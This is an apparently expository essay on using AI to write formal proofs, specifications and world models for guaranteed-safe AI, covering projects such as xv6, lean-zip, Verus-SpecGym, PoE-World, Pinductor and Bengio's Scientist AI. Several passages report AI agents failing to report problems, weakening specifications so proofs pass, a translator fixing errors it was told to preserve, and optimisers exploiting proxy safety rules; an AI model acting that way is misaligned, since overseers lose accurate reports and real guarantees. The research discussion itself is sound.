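Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account of AI proving, describes how an expert in formal methods found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps but needed him as a "project manager". That description is still fair, though the projects are now far larger.

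Kaashoek and Zeldovich found agents weakest at choosing abstractions. The agents first wrote every specification for xv6's file system in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks. The specifications became so long and brittle that the agents couldn't finish. The proofs succeeded after the researchers made the agents introduce abstractions for files, directories and the directory tree. Agents were also poor at deciding which function should own which memory, but they were good at the proofs once somebody had decided this.

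Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal. One agent, asked to make every specification record which processor core was running, started to rewrite the entire development and never converged. The researchers usually stopped the agent, threw away its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each. Kaashoek and Zeldovich attribute these failures to their own incomplete understanding of the problem, which the failed attempts helped to correct.

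Adding agents sometimes helped. One agent had been stuck for about two days on a proof about the disk cache when the researchers gave its notes to a second agent and then a third, which found flaws in the design. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in about two hours.

Changing a specification remained slow, because many other files depended on each one. Agents also tended not to mention problems. Near the end, the researchers asked one to file away the finished projects, expecting to hear that everything was complete. It replied that the theorem about surviving power cuts was vacuous, because the theorem assumed that the disk was fresh at every restart. An agent had written this down in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

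### Bugs in and around the checker

In 2026 Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in its trusted kernel that could have let it accept a false theorem. Such bugs matter more when an AI is searching for proofs, because a program rewarded for passing the checker may stumble on a flaw that no honest mathematician would. A good defence is to export each proof and run it through a second, independently written checker, so that a false proof would have to pass both.

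The software around the kernel is much larger and less carefully examined. In *lean-zip*, AI agents rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. Its main theorem is that, for any data smaller than one gibibyte, at any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original (De Moura, 2026). A programmer who writes at kirancodes.me then searched the library for errors with a fuzzer and Claude, which had a very hard time finding any but did find two (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). One let an attacker make the program stop working, because nobody had written a specification for that case. The other was a memory overflow in the C++ code that every compiled Lean program runs on, which the proofs assume to be correct.

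Kaashoek and Zeldovich found another gap when they moved their project to Lean. The tool that translated the processor model into Lean mistranslated "and" and "or", so that both sides were evaluated even where the original would have stopped after the first. Some "verified" systems are simply incomplete. An Ethereum Foundation review of SP1, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly, found that its announced verification still assumed that memory behaves consistently and that certain lookup tables were right.

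### What has become cheaper

AI has probably cut the human labour of writing a proof by a factor of 25 to 50 when the statement, the model of the machine and the overall design of the proof already exist. This estimate comes from the CompCert port, and assumes that six weeks of one person's time replaced roughly the three to six person-years that the original took. When people also have to invent the design, the xv6 project suggests a factor of 17 to 30 for researchers as expert as the two who did it, and the Move project suggests a factor of four or five. Routine repairs now take under an hour instead of days.

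Computing is now a real expense, though still a small one compared with the salaries it replaces. Checking also takes more time because the proofs are much longer. The whole xv6 proof takes 81 minutes to check on a 24-core machine. The agents' Lean version is half as long and can be checked about five times faster, so some of this time is avoidable.

The effort has fallen much less for choosing good abstractions, writing the top-level statement and making sure that the model matches the machine. For xv6, checking the model against the machine meant running 77 small test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. The results differed from the model's in 35 ways. In one case, a disk could carry out requests in an order that the model did not allow. The bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) put it in *The proof is in the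 spec*.

If the software splits as neatly as the earlier estimate assumed, verifying ten million lines would take about 840 person-years at the xv6 rate, down from 14,700 at seL4's. The proofs would total about a billion lines, which nearly 700 machines like the one used for xv6 could check in an hour and a half. No one would need to read those lines, but people would still have to design some 1,500 separate proofs and agree on what each should establish.

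## Can AI write specifications that say what people mean?

When machines write and check the proofs, a mistaken specification becomes one of the easiest ways for a verified system to go wrong. Take a sorting routine. A first specification might require only that the output be in ascending order:

for all positions i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j]

If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. An AI could deliver that program with a valid proof. Requiring the output to contain every number in the input and no others isn't enough, because given 3, 1, 3, a program could return 1, 3 and lose one of the threes. The output has to be a permutation of the input, meaning the same numbers in some order, with repeats counted.

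| Output for the input 3, 1, 3 | Accepted if it must be in order | Accepted if it must also contain the same numbers | Accepted if it must also be a permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty list) | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | No | No |

Experts can overlook simple mistakes in specifications written by AI. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although an empty result satisfies it. An automated test exposed the fault. Replacing an "if" with "if and only if" fixed it by requiring the result to include every shared element.

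### Ways to be wrong

A specification can fail in several ways:

- It can be too weak. Suppose a program must find the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A specification that only requires a 20 at the returned position also accepts the third one.
- It can be too strong. If it assumes that each number is larger than the last, it excludes this list altogether.
- It can be contradictory. No program can put 1 and 2 in ascending order with the largest first. If the contradiction is in the assumptions about the input, every program passes, because no input meets them.
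- It can be about the wrong thing, such as descending order.
- It can be true for trivial reasons. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches a maximum. The correct statement is that some *x* exists with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every *y*. With the order swapped, it becomes "for every *y* there is some *x* with f(y) ≤ f(x)", which anyone can prove by choosing *x* = *y*.

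Let *R* be the set of input–output pairs that people would accept, and *S* the set that the formal specification accepts. The specification is faithful if *S* = *R*. It is too weak if *S* contains a pair outside *R*, and too strong if *R* contains a pair outside *S*. Researchers use "sound" and "complete" inconsistently for these properties. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts all correct behaviour, while Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call it sound if it accepts only correct behaviour.

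### Drafting and testing

An AI can draft a specification from ordinary language, existing code or a test suite. Ordinary language is ambiguous. In Lahiri's example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could call for either 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. Code is exact, but it may contain the bug that the specification should expose. Tests cover only the cases that their writers thought to include.

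Nobody can check a draft specification directly against the user's intention, because that intention exists only in the user's head. One way to catch a bad draft is to test whether it accepts a known correct output and rejects altered versions of it. For a sorting program given the input 3, 1, 3, the draft should accept 1, 3, 3 and reject 1, 3 or an empty list. The proportion of altered outputs it rejects is a measure of how tightly it constrains the output. This test can be run before anyone has written the program.

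AI can also find out what users mean by asking them about concrete cases. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and his collaborators built, generates several programs from one request and looks for an input for which they give different outputs. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats. In a small controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it.

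The same method works on two drafts of a specification. Software can search for an output that one accepts and the other rejects, such as 1, 3 in the table above, and the user has to judge only that output. The search won't reveal a misreading that both drafts share.

A second AI can translate the formal draft back into prose for the user to compare with the original request. People can also run an automatic prover on the draft. A quick proof of a famous open problem, or a disproof of something every expert believes, usually means the formal statement is wrong.

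### How often the drafts are wrong

Agarwal and colleagues asked AI agents to write only the specification for each of 581 programming competition problems. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 of computing per problem. It could run the verifier and see three sample cases, all of them valid. The hidden tests, about 230 per problem, included "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. A specification counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every test.

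Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 per cent. Three open-weight models scored between 21 and 26 per cent. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the scores are probably out of date, but the kinds of error may last longer. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent if the testers had checked only that its specifications accepted valid cases. In about 19 per cent of problems, then, its specification accepted all the valid cases but also at least one invalid case. Of 187 problems that it specified incorrectly, it still wrote a correct Python program for 153.

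Some scores are much lower, mostly because specifications are hard to evaluate. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications in Rocq for 164 short programs. An AI prover then tried to prove that each specification accepted the known correct outputs. It succeeded for 28 per cent of the best model's specifications, but for only 30 per cent of specifications that experts had written and reviewed, so most of the failures were probably the prover's. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested open-weight models on writing specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems that change over time. The best of four ways of prompting them produced a specification that passed a model checker in 8.6 per cent of attempts. The other three scored zero because of errors with files and modules,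 so their scores are little evidence of whether the models understood the task.

### Specifications that copy the bug

Code that may be wrong is the hardest case for an AI drafting specifications, and also the most common in practice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a C program, without telling them whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 500 were correct and 903 contained human mistakes. If a program is buggy, a faithful specification should make the proof fail.

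The researchers could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the buggy programs. This is probably an underestimate for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, because about 300 of its specifications were too complex to classify. Among specifications that wrongly accepted a buggy program, more had copied the program's behaviour than were simply too weak (27 versus 6 for GPT-5.5).

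One of the correct programs counts the cells in a pattern that starts as one cell and grows at each stage by adding every cell that shares a side with it. The program computes the number of cells at stage *n* as 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote a rule for how many cells each stage adds. This was closer to what the requirement meant, but the automatic prover couldn't show that the rule and the formula agree. If the formula had been wrong, the copied specification would have been wrong too, and the proof would still have succeeded.

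A proof under an AI-written specification is nonetheless some evidence that a program is correct. Given both the requirement and the code, GPT-5.5 wrote specifications under which 25 per cent of the correct programs and 3.7 per cent of the buggy ones passed. If half the programs in a batch were buggy, about one in eight of those that passed would be buggy, which is far too many for a safety certificate. But the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode, which probably made the results worse, and their basic test allowed only one attempt.

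The researchers let the models repeatedly revise their specifications using the verifier's error messages, with another AI deciding when to stop. This improved two of the models' results on buggy programs but made GPT-5.5's slightly worse. When a proof fails, the model has to decide whether the program or the specification is at fault, and it may simply change the specification, as some of the xv6 agents did.

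Translation can also hide mistakes by correcting them. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' written proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, that prevented the Lean version from compiling. The software revised the step until it compiled, which fixed the student's error even though the software had been instructed to preserve errors. An engineer whose draft safety rule contained a mistake would want to be told about it rather than given a formal version of a slightly different rule. *FaithformBench* (2026) therefore requires a faithful translation to keep a false claim false.

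The back-translation into prose was more reliable, with errors in only four of the 40 unfaithful cases in *LeanSide*. But this doesn't show how often a reader would notice a mistake by reading the prose version.

### Theorems that nobody meant

Mathematics offers a stricter test, because the original statements are precise and experts care about every word. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed each one in depth. The team then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to search for subtle errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. Another seven matched their papers, but the papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was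 false.

Experts therefore made errors in more than a fifth of their statements and missed them in review, and AI found them. This is good evidence that AI can improve specifications, whoever writes them. It doesn't show how many errors both the experts and the models missed, though nobody had found another by early October. By then, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 are true, but they could still be easier than the originals.

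Formal Conjectures, a collection of mathematical problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains, has a similar record. Contributors had merged 511 fixes to misstated problems by October 2026, according to Browning and colleagues. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) classifies 291 such errors. In more than four-fifths of them, the original problem was clear and the mistake was made in formalizing it. An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven differed slightly in meaning from the originals but were still valid problems and at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

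The maintainers regularly run AI provers on the whole collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find misstated problems. *h1* (2026) presents an AI prover that proved eight targets from the collection, two of them only after someone had repaired the formal statement. One of the faulty statements applied a measure to a graph instead of to its complement, the graph that joins exactly the pairs of points the original leaves unjoined. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that, in a widely used set of competition problems, a missing pair of parentheses made a true inequality impossible to prove.

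Some publicly announced AI proofs have also left doubt about whether the statement proved was the one intended. In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of problem 124 on a well-known list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked that someone confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". The formal version contained an unintended extra assumption. Aristotle's proof didn't use it, but the proof still settled an easier version of the problem than the one in a 1996 paper, and that harder version remained open at the time. The posted wording of problem 728 was vague, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the first AI proof settled one reading of it, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that one. Mathematicians accepted the problem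 as resolved after further AI proofs.

Definitions are particularly difficult. *AIProver* (2026) cites an expert review of a formalization by Claude that found Claude good at repairing proofs but poor at writing definitions. Browning and colleagues stated results from only 50 of the 207 papers they considered, partly because Lean's library still lacks many of the concepts in the rest. In some areas, theorems often can't be stated until someone has defined the basic objects.

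### When the property is "causes no harm"

People who use a grid controller or a hospital system mainly want it to cause no harm. But nobody has a formal definition of harm, and a specification can include only quantities in the world model. Engineers therefore have to use a proxy, a measurable condition that usually goes along with safety, such as a voltage or temperature staying within limits.

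Testing a draft specification is also harder for a power grid than for a sorting program, where anyone can list correct and incorrect outputs. A grid operator could replay ten years of records and confirm that the specification accepts the ordinary days and rejects the blackouts, but the records contain only plans that people thought of. Asking the user is less conclusive too, because a grid affects millions of people who would give different answers.

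The specification for the island grid limited only the chance of the battery running empty, so a controller could easily meet it by disconnecting every house. The first sorting specification was too weak in the same way, because a program could meet it by returning an empty list.

Suppose the engineers add a rule that no house may be without power for more than an hour at a stretch. A controller designed to save fuel can cut off a house for 59 minutes, reconnect it for one minute and repeat, leaving it without power 98 per cent of the time without breaking any rule. If the engineers limit outages to three hours a year, the controller can lower the voltage until the refrigerators stop, which doesn't count as an outage because the house is still connected.

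A human operator would never try this, so the one-hour rule might work well for decades, but only because the operator already knows what the rule is for. An AI that searches widely for cheap plans can find plans that the rule fails to exclude. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful in a way the specification misses, and these plans are also the cheapest. An AI that compares ten plans will come across one about once in a thousand searches, while an AI that compares a million will come across about a hundred and choose one of them.

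Critics of guaranteed-safe AI cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proof doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that the plan meets the specification, which is a proxy for what people want. The proof can even make matters worse if people trust it and relax other precautions.

### Regions to stay out of

Nora Ammann's reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is to specify less. She doesn't want engineers to write down human preferences in general. They would list the states that a particular system must not enter, and describe the useful work in a separate specification. The verifier then has what engineers call a reach-avoid problem. If *x*ₜ is the state at time *t*, *G* the set of goal states and *U* the set of unsafe ones, the plan must satisfy

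xₜ ∈ G for some t ≤ N, and xₛ ∉ U for every s ≤ t.

For the island, *G* might be the states in which every house has received its power for the day, and *U* the states in which the battery is empty or any voltage is outside its allowed range. The "reach" requirement rules out a controller that disconnects everyone, much as the permutation clause ruled out the empty list.

Specifying a forbidden region is easier than encoding values for two reasons. First, a description of what people value has to rank every possible outcome, and an AI that maximises it will favour the outcomes the description overrates most. A forbidden region avoids this because it gives the AI no reward for pushing a safety score ever higher. Second, engineers can make the region larger than necessary. If equipment fails at 260 volts, they can forbid anything above 250, giving up a little performance for a safety margin.

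But an AI with another goal, such as saving fuel, still gains by operating at the edge of the forbidden region, or by causing harm that the region doesn't describe. The island's controller could keep every voltage perfect by running its dirtiest generator beside a school. The engineers can add air quality to the model once somebody thinks of it. Grid engineers have learned how grids hurt people for more than a century, so their list of harms is probably nearly complete, but nobody has such a list for an AI that designs organisms or advises governments.

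Ammann quotes a similar objection from Tom Dietterich, who wrote that safety in an open world "cannot be proved" because it depends on perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. She responds largely by recommending the approach only for well-understood domains.

The most promising part of her reply is probably the AI assistant that would look for surprising consequences of a draft specification. It could search for the worst plan the draft allows and show it to the engineers. People who would never have thought of a 59-minute outage would reject it immediately, because it is easier to recognise harm in a concrete case than to define it. The AI audit of the *Annals* statements supports the idea, since it found errors that specialists had overlooked. However, the search would have to be about as thorough as the one the controlled AI makes, and reviewers may not recognise some harms even when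 they see them.

### Is an explicit specification easier to audit?

Ammann grants that a gap remains between what people intend and what they specify, but argues that most approaches to AI safety have the same problem. She says one advantage of her approach is that different people can read and criticise an explicit specification. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles, but it isn't entirely clear how those principles translate into the model's behaviour.

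Written principles are at least as easy to read as a formal specification, but training gives a model only a tendency to follow them, whereas a verifier enforces a formal specification exactly as written, within the world model. The principles can, however, use words such as "harm" and "honesty", which a verifier can't apply. A developer could reasonably want both, with the formal specification covering the few dangers that engineers can state precisely.

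The evidence from mathematics and programming supports a modest version of Ammann's claim. Expert readers missed the fault in the "strong" specification and the errors in 11 of the 50 *Annals* statements, so an audit by readers alone is unreliable. But because those specifications were explicit, someone could test them, find the errors and correct them permanently, which nobody can do with whatever notion of harm a neural network has learned.

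The statements in Formal Conjectures have improved because mathematicians and several AI provers have worked on them repeatedly. A safety specification for one hospital would get much less attention unless its owner paid for it. AI reviewers can do some of this checking, but they miss errors. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that concrete tests had shown to be wrong. A different model would probably catch some of these, though models trained on similar data may well miss the same errors.

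The amount an auditor must read depends mostly on the definitions. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the parts of a Lean project that people must read to be sure a theorem means what they think. The tool cut the reading by 94 to 99 per cent on average in three projects that were mostly proofs, but by only 27 per cent in a cryptography project that was mostly definitions. A one-line rule that the battery must not run empty would depend on the world model's definitions, much as the short xv6 theorem did, so an auditor would have to read most of the model as well.

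## Can AI write world models that support guarantees?

Since 2024, researchers have shown that language models can write small world models as computer programs, often from very little data. Researchers usually judge such a program by how well it predicts or how well an agent plays using it. To support a guarantee, the program must also allow for events that nobody recorded.

### Programs that explain the data

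Later work has followed the approach in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024). The agent begins by acting mostly at random and recording what happens. GPT-4 then writes a world model, a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The agent runs the function on the recorded steps and shows GPT-4 any steps the function gets wrong, and GPT-4 revises the code. An ordinary planning program then uses the world model to search for actions that reach the goal.

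In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a first draft of the world model might let the player push a box anywhere. If the record includes a push that did nothing because a wall stood behind the box, the draft fails on that step and GPT-4 adds a check for walls.

WorldCoder had a working model of Sokoban after 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4 almost certainly knew Sokoban already, but it solved only about 15 per cent of basic levels when it chose each move itself after reasoning in words. Tang and colleagues added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and WorldCoder learned that rule too.

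When several programs fit the data, WorldCoder favors one in which the goal is reachable. This optimism helps exploration, since an agent that assumes a door will open will try it. A verifier should instead check the plan against the model, among those that fit the data, in which the plan does the most harm.

WorldCoder handles only deterministic worlds whose states are lists of named objects. Later systems relaxed this. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player". If program *i* gives a possible next value the probability *pᵢ*, the combined model gives it a probability proportional to

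p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

Training fits the weights *θ* to the data and deletes programs with very low weights. Suppose one program with weight 1 gives "moves left" a probability of 90 per cent and "stays still" 10 per cent, and a poor one with weight 0.1 gives the reverse. The combined model gives "moves left" 88 per cent, so the poor program changes the prediction only slightly.

PoE-World used less than a minute of play to write a world model of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The program had over 4,000 lines of code, compared with fewer than 100 for WorldCoder's. On 1,000 random frames, PoE-World predicted the next frame correctly 31 per cent of the time and WorldCoder 10 per cent. An agent planning with PoE-World's program reached the game's first key in five of nine attempts. A standard learning algorithm without a world model never scored in 20 million steps, though after the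 same number of steps at Pong it played far better than PoE-World.

Other researchers have worked on modeling chance and using real data. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes learning weighted laws from a single unguided episode. In *G-Sim* (2025), a language model proposes a simulator's structure and a separate procedure adjusts it to real-world data. But *CASSANDRA* (2026) points out that PoE-World and the system in *One Life to Learn* remain untested in complex, highly random environments.

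### Ten demonstrations and three episodes

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach directly with a neural world model. The paper's system, Pinductor, works in settings where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In most of the tasks, the agent sees only some of the squares of a small grid as it moves around, and it may have to avoid lava or unlock a door. The other tasks are Minesweeper and Block, a puzzle about stacks of blocks in which the agent sees only the block it holds and the stack below its gripper.

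The language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, received ten demonstrations the researchers had recorded by hand, a short task description, and the names of the objects and actions, but no explanation of what the actions do. It wrote four functions defining how an episode may start, what each action does, what the agent sees, and what earns a reward.

Scoring these functions is tricky because nobody tells Pinductor the true state of the grid either. It therefore makes many guesses at the hidden state, moves each guess forward using the program, and compares the view the program predicts with the view the agent really had. A guess loses weight according to

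weight ∝ exp(−d / κ),

where *d* measures the mismatch and *κ* sets how strict the comparison is. With *κ* at 1, a guess that gets nine of ten visible squares right keeps a weight of about 0.73, and one that gets five right keeps 0.125. A program scores well if some of its guesses keep matching what the agent sees. The language model then receives the score and the worst failures, and revises the code.

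Most of Pinductor's success came from revising its programs. On the lava task, programs written in a single attempt won 8 per cent of episodes, and programs from the full process won 83 per cent. After playing only three episodes of its own in each task, Pinductor performed roughly as well as DreamerV3, a leading neural world model that had the same demonstrations and 1,000 episodes of practice. Pinductor did better on lava and easy Minesweeper and worse on two of the grid tasks. On the rest, their average rewards differed by at most 0.06.

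Block shows what can go wrong:

| Method | Sees the hidden state while learning | Average reward | Episodes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinductor | No | 0.16 | 60% |
| An earlier program-writing system | Yes | 0.35 | 100% |
| Hand-written correct model, with Pinductor's planner | Not needed | 0.26 | 97% |

Even the correct model earned less than the system with privileged information, because working out the hidden stacks takes time. Six and colleagues traced the rest of Pinductor's shortfall to one rule about what the gripper does at the end of the row. Programs with different versions of this rule fit the ten demonstrations equally well, and the agent's own play did not reliably correct a wrong version. When the researchers sent the language model the same request 50 times, it wrote an exactly correct model of Block in 36 per cent of attempts.

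The researchers also tested the program-writing methods on balancing a pole on a cart, where positions vary continuously, and the methods did poorly. Some of the draft programs had sensible equations, which suggests the difficulty was finding the right numbers for them.

### Unfamiliar games and a real robot

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games without instructions. People can solve them, but the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, May 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game and checks that the model reproduces every past observation. A helper program compares each prediction with the real game and stops the plan at the first mismatch, much like the runtime monitor in a guaranteed-safe design. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games.

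Two months later, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, also tested whether the explicit model was necessary. At the highest effort setting, an agent that was required only to keep notes in ordinary language, but could still run short scripts, also completed every level. With the older models, switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 often raised scores more than changing the method did, as Sutton would expect. The agent with a checked program still scored highest in every comparison, but it used substantially more resources. The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so its result may partly reflect familiarity with them.

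*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li et al., 2026) applied the method to robots. Its agent starts with a physics engine, which handles motion and contact between rigid objects, and uses Claude Opus 5 to write code for whatever the engine lacks, such as glue, wind or heating water. The agent estimates the unknown numbers in that code separately, which deals with the difficulty Pinductor had with the pole.

Suppose a robot presses two glued blocks together for 10 seconds and they come apart when it lifts one. After 40 seconds they hold. The blocks look the same in both cases, so the robot adds a hidden counter for contact time to its world model, with a curing threshold somewhere between 10 and 40 seconds. If every value in that range is equally likely, waiting 35 seconds has a 25/30, or 83 per cent, chance of working. The robot can wait longer, or it can test a joint at 25 seconds, which will halve the range.

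The agent does this by drawing many possible values, simulating each plan under all of them, and choosing the plan that succeeds most often. It succeeded in every run across five simulated settings and took fewer steps than the alternatives Liang and colleagues tested. On a real robot, it learned the force of the wind and the masses of some dominoes well enough to complete a task.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can write explicit models of physical things. The settings are still tabletops with a few objects, and the estimate of 83 per cent covers only what the program represents. If glue cures more slowly in a cold room and every test took place in a warm one, no value of the threshold is right for the cold room. The agent adds a missing mechanism only after it observes something the existing program can't explain.

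### A perfect score and a missing rule

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much a missing rule can matter. He added a rule to a small board game that the player with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides 2.5 per cent of games under random play, but about half of games between competent players.

Language models wrote programs for such games, and he accepted a program once it predicted every step correctly in a sample of random games. A program without the extra rule could pass this test, and it was right about more than 98 per cent of the positions that a good player considers. But a player that planned with it won only 40.4 per cent of games against an opponent with the true rules, whereas an equal player would have won 49.5 per cent.

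The chance that *N* random games all miss a rule that arises in a fraction *r* of them is (1 − r)ᴺ. For three levels of rarity, it comes to:

| How often the rule matters in random tests | Chance that 100 tests miss it | Chance that 10,000 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 8% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

The dangers that a safety case has to cover are often in the bottom row. By the rule of thumb used for the heater, a program that makes no mistakes in 2,000 random tests has an error rate of at most about 0.15 per cent on such tests, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests, and both an AI looking for the best plan and an attacker select situations very differently.

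Testing can improve if it covers the situations the planner reaches. In another game that Aguilar Martín built, a faulty model passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every real game. When he replaced one of the random games with one played by a trusted strong player, the test exposed the fault. But he had a strong player and the true rules to check against, and an engineer modelling an epidemic has neither.

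Checking that a program is internally consistent doesn't show that its rules are right. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of three toy worlds in plain words and had them write programs to simulate those worlds. They accepted a program if it ran and never broke certain declared conditions, say that a stock level stays above zero. The accepted programs stayed exact over 20 steps in all 24 trials, while a language model predicting each step itself never did. But when a much weaker language model wrote the programs, the same checks accepted all of them, though none had every rule right.

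### Asking people who know the system

Aguilar Martín found that language models reliably encoded rules he stated in words. When he left a rule out, they did not recover it from examples, even ones he chose to show it in action. This may be partly specific to his set-up, since agents on ARC-AGI-3 infer rules that nobody gives them. But it suggests that the easiest way to get a rare event into a world model is often to have someone who knows about it describe it.

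Dalrymple's programme funded one such project, the start-up HASH's work on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed people in the industry, built mathematical models and looked for the most promising uses of a verified system. It is now building and testing some of these with industrial partners.

Interviews can reveal rare events that are missing from the records. If a type of freezer failure happens once every ten years on average, five years of shipment records have a 61 per cent chance of containing none. A warehouse manager with twenty years in the job has probably seen one and can describe what happened next. An AI could turn her description into code and show her simulated failures to check that the code is right.

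ARIA credits the models to the team, not to an AI, and has published no accuracy figures for them. The project therefore illustrates how experts and AI might write a model together, but it isn't yet evidence that this produces models accurate enough for guarantees.

### Many theories instead of one

WorldCoder ends up with one program, although many others may fit its data. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes keeping the others too. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) describes the current form of his plan, Scientist AI, which takes no actions. Its world model generates theories and estimates how probable each one is given the evidence. A second part uses these theories to answer questions, such as how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm. It gives several possible answers with probabilities, so the system can serve as a guardrail without relying on a single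 theory.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory *τ* given data *D* is

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ),

which is how plausible the theory was beforehand multiplied by how well it predicts the data. Nobody can list all the theories. Just ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ diagrams of which ones cause which. Bengio's idea is to train a neural network to build theories piece by piece, so that it produces each one in proportion to its probability. If three theories have scores of 6, 3 and 1, the network should produce them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time.

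For a safety check, the less likely theories can matter most. In the island grid example, suppose the model with independent hours has a probability of 99 per cent, and a model in which calm hours come in long runs has 1 per cent. If a plan has a 1.3 in 1,000 chance of emptying the battery under the first model and a 1 in 5 chance under the second, the weighted average is about 3.3 in 1,000. That exceeds the permitted 1 in 500, so the plan fails, although it would pass under the first model alone.

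A stricter rule comes closer to a guarantee. A verifier could keep every theory whose probability is still above a hundredth of its starting value, and reject any plan that is too dangerous according to any of them. If the true theory is among the candidates, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the verifier never discards it, however much data arrives.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Joar Skalse, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, debated Bengio's plan in the comments on the forum post announcing the paper. Greenblatt asked how an AI that had to satisfy a million theories could do anything. Skalse answered that theories can disagree about most things and still agree on what matters. For example, nobody can guess the floor plan of a random building, but nearly every candidate plan has a door and a roof.

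Greenblatt also thought that an ensemble of ordinary neural networks would provide most of the benefit, and that the hard part was producing theories that people could interpret. Skalse replied that training five networks instead of one does little in practice, but accepted that the advantages of a Bayesian method would remain speculative until someone had a specific algorithm to analyse.

Greenblatt's second point is more damaging for guarantees, because a verifier can't identify which theories predict harm unless it can find the harm in them. Sampling can also miss rare cases. If a theory has a probability of 1 in 1,000, 100 samples will miss it about nine times in ten. And if every candidate theory leaves out calm spells, the true theory isn't among them, and the 99 per cent figure no longer means anything.

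### From a detailed model to a coarse one

A proof can connect two models of the same thing. Suppose an AI writes a detailed simulation of the island's battery that runs minute by minute, and engineers want to check plans in a simpler model that runs hour by hour. Let *α* turn a detailed state into a simple one, for example by rounding the charge down to whole units. The simple model covers the detailed one if, for every detailed state *s* and action *a*,

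α(next(s, a)) is among the states that the simple model allows after α(s) and a,

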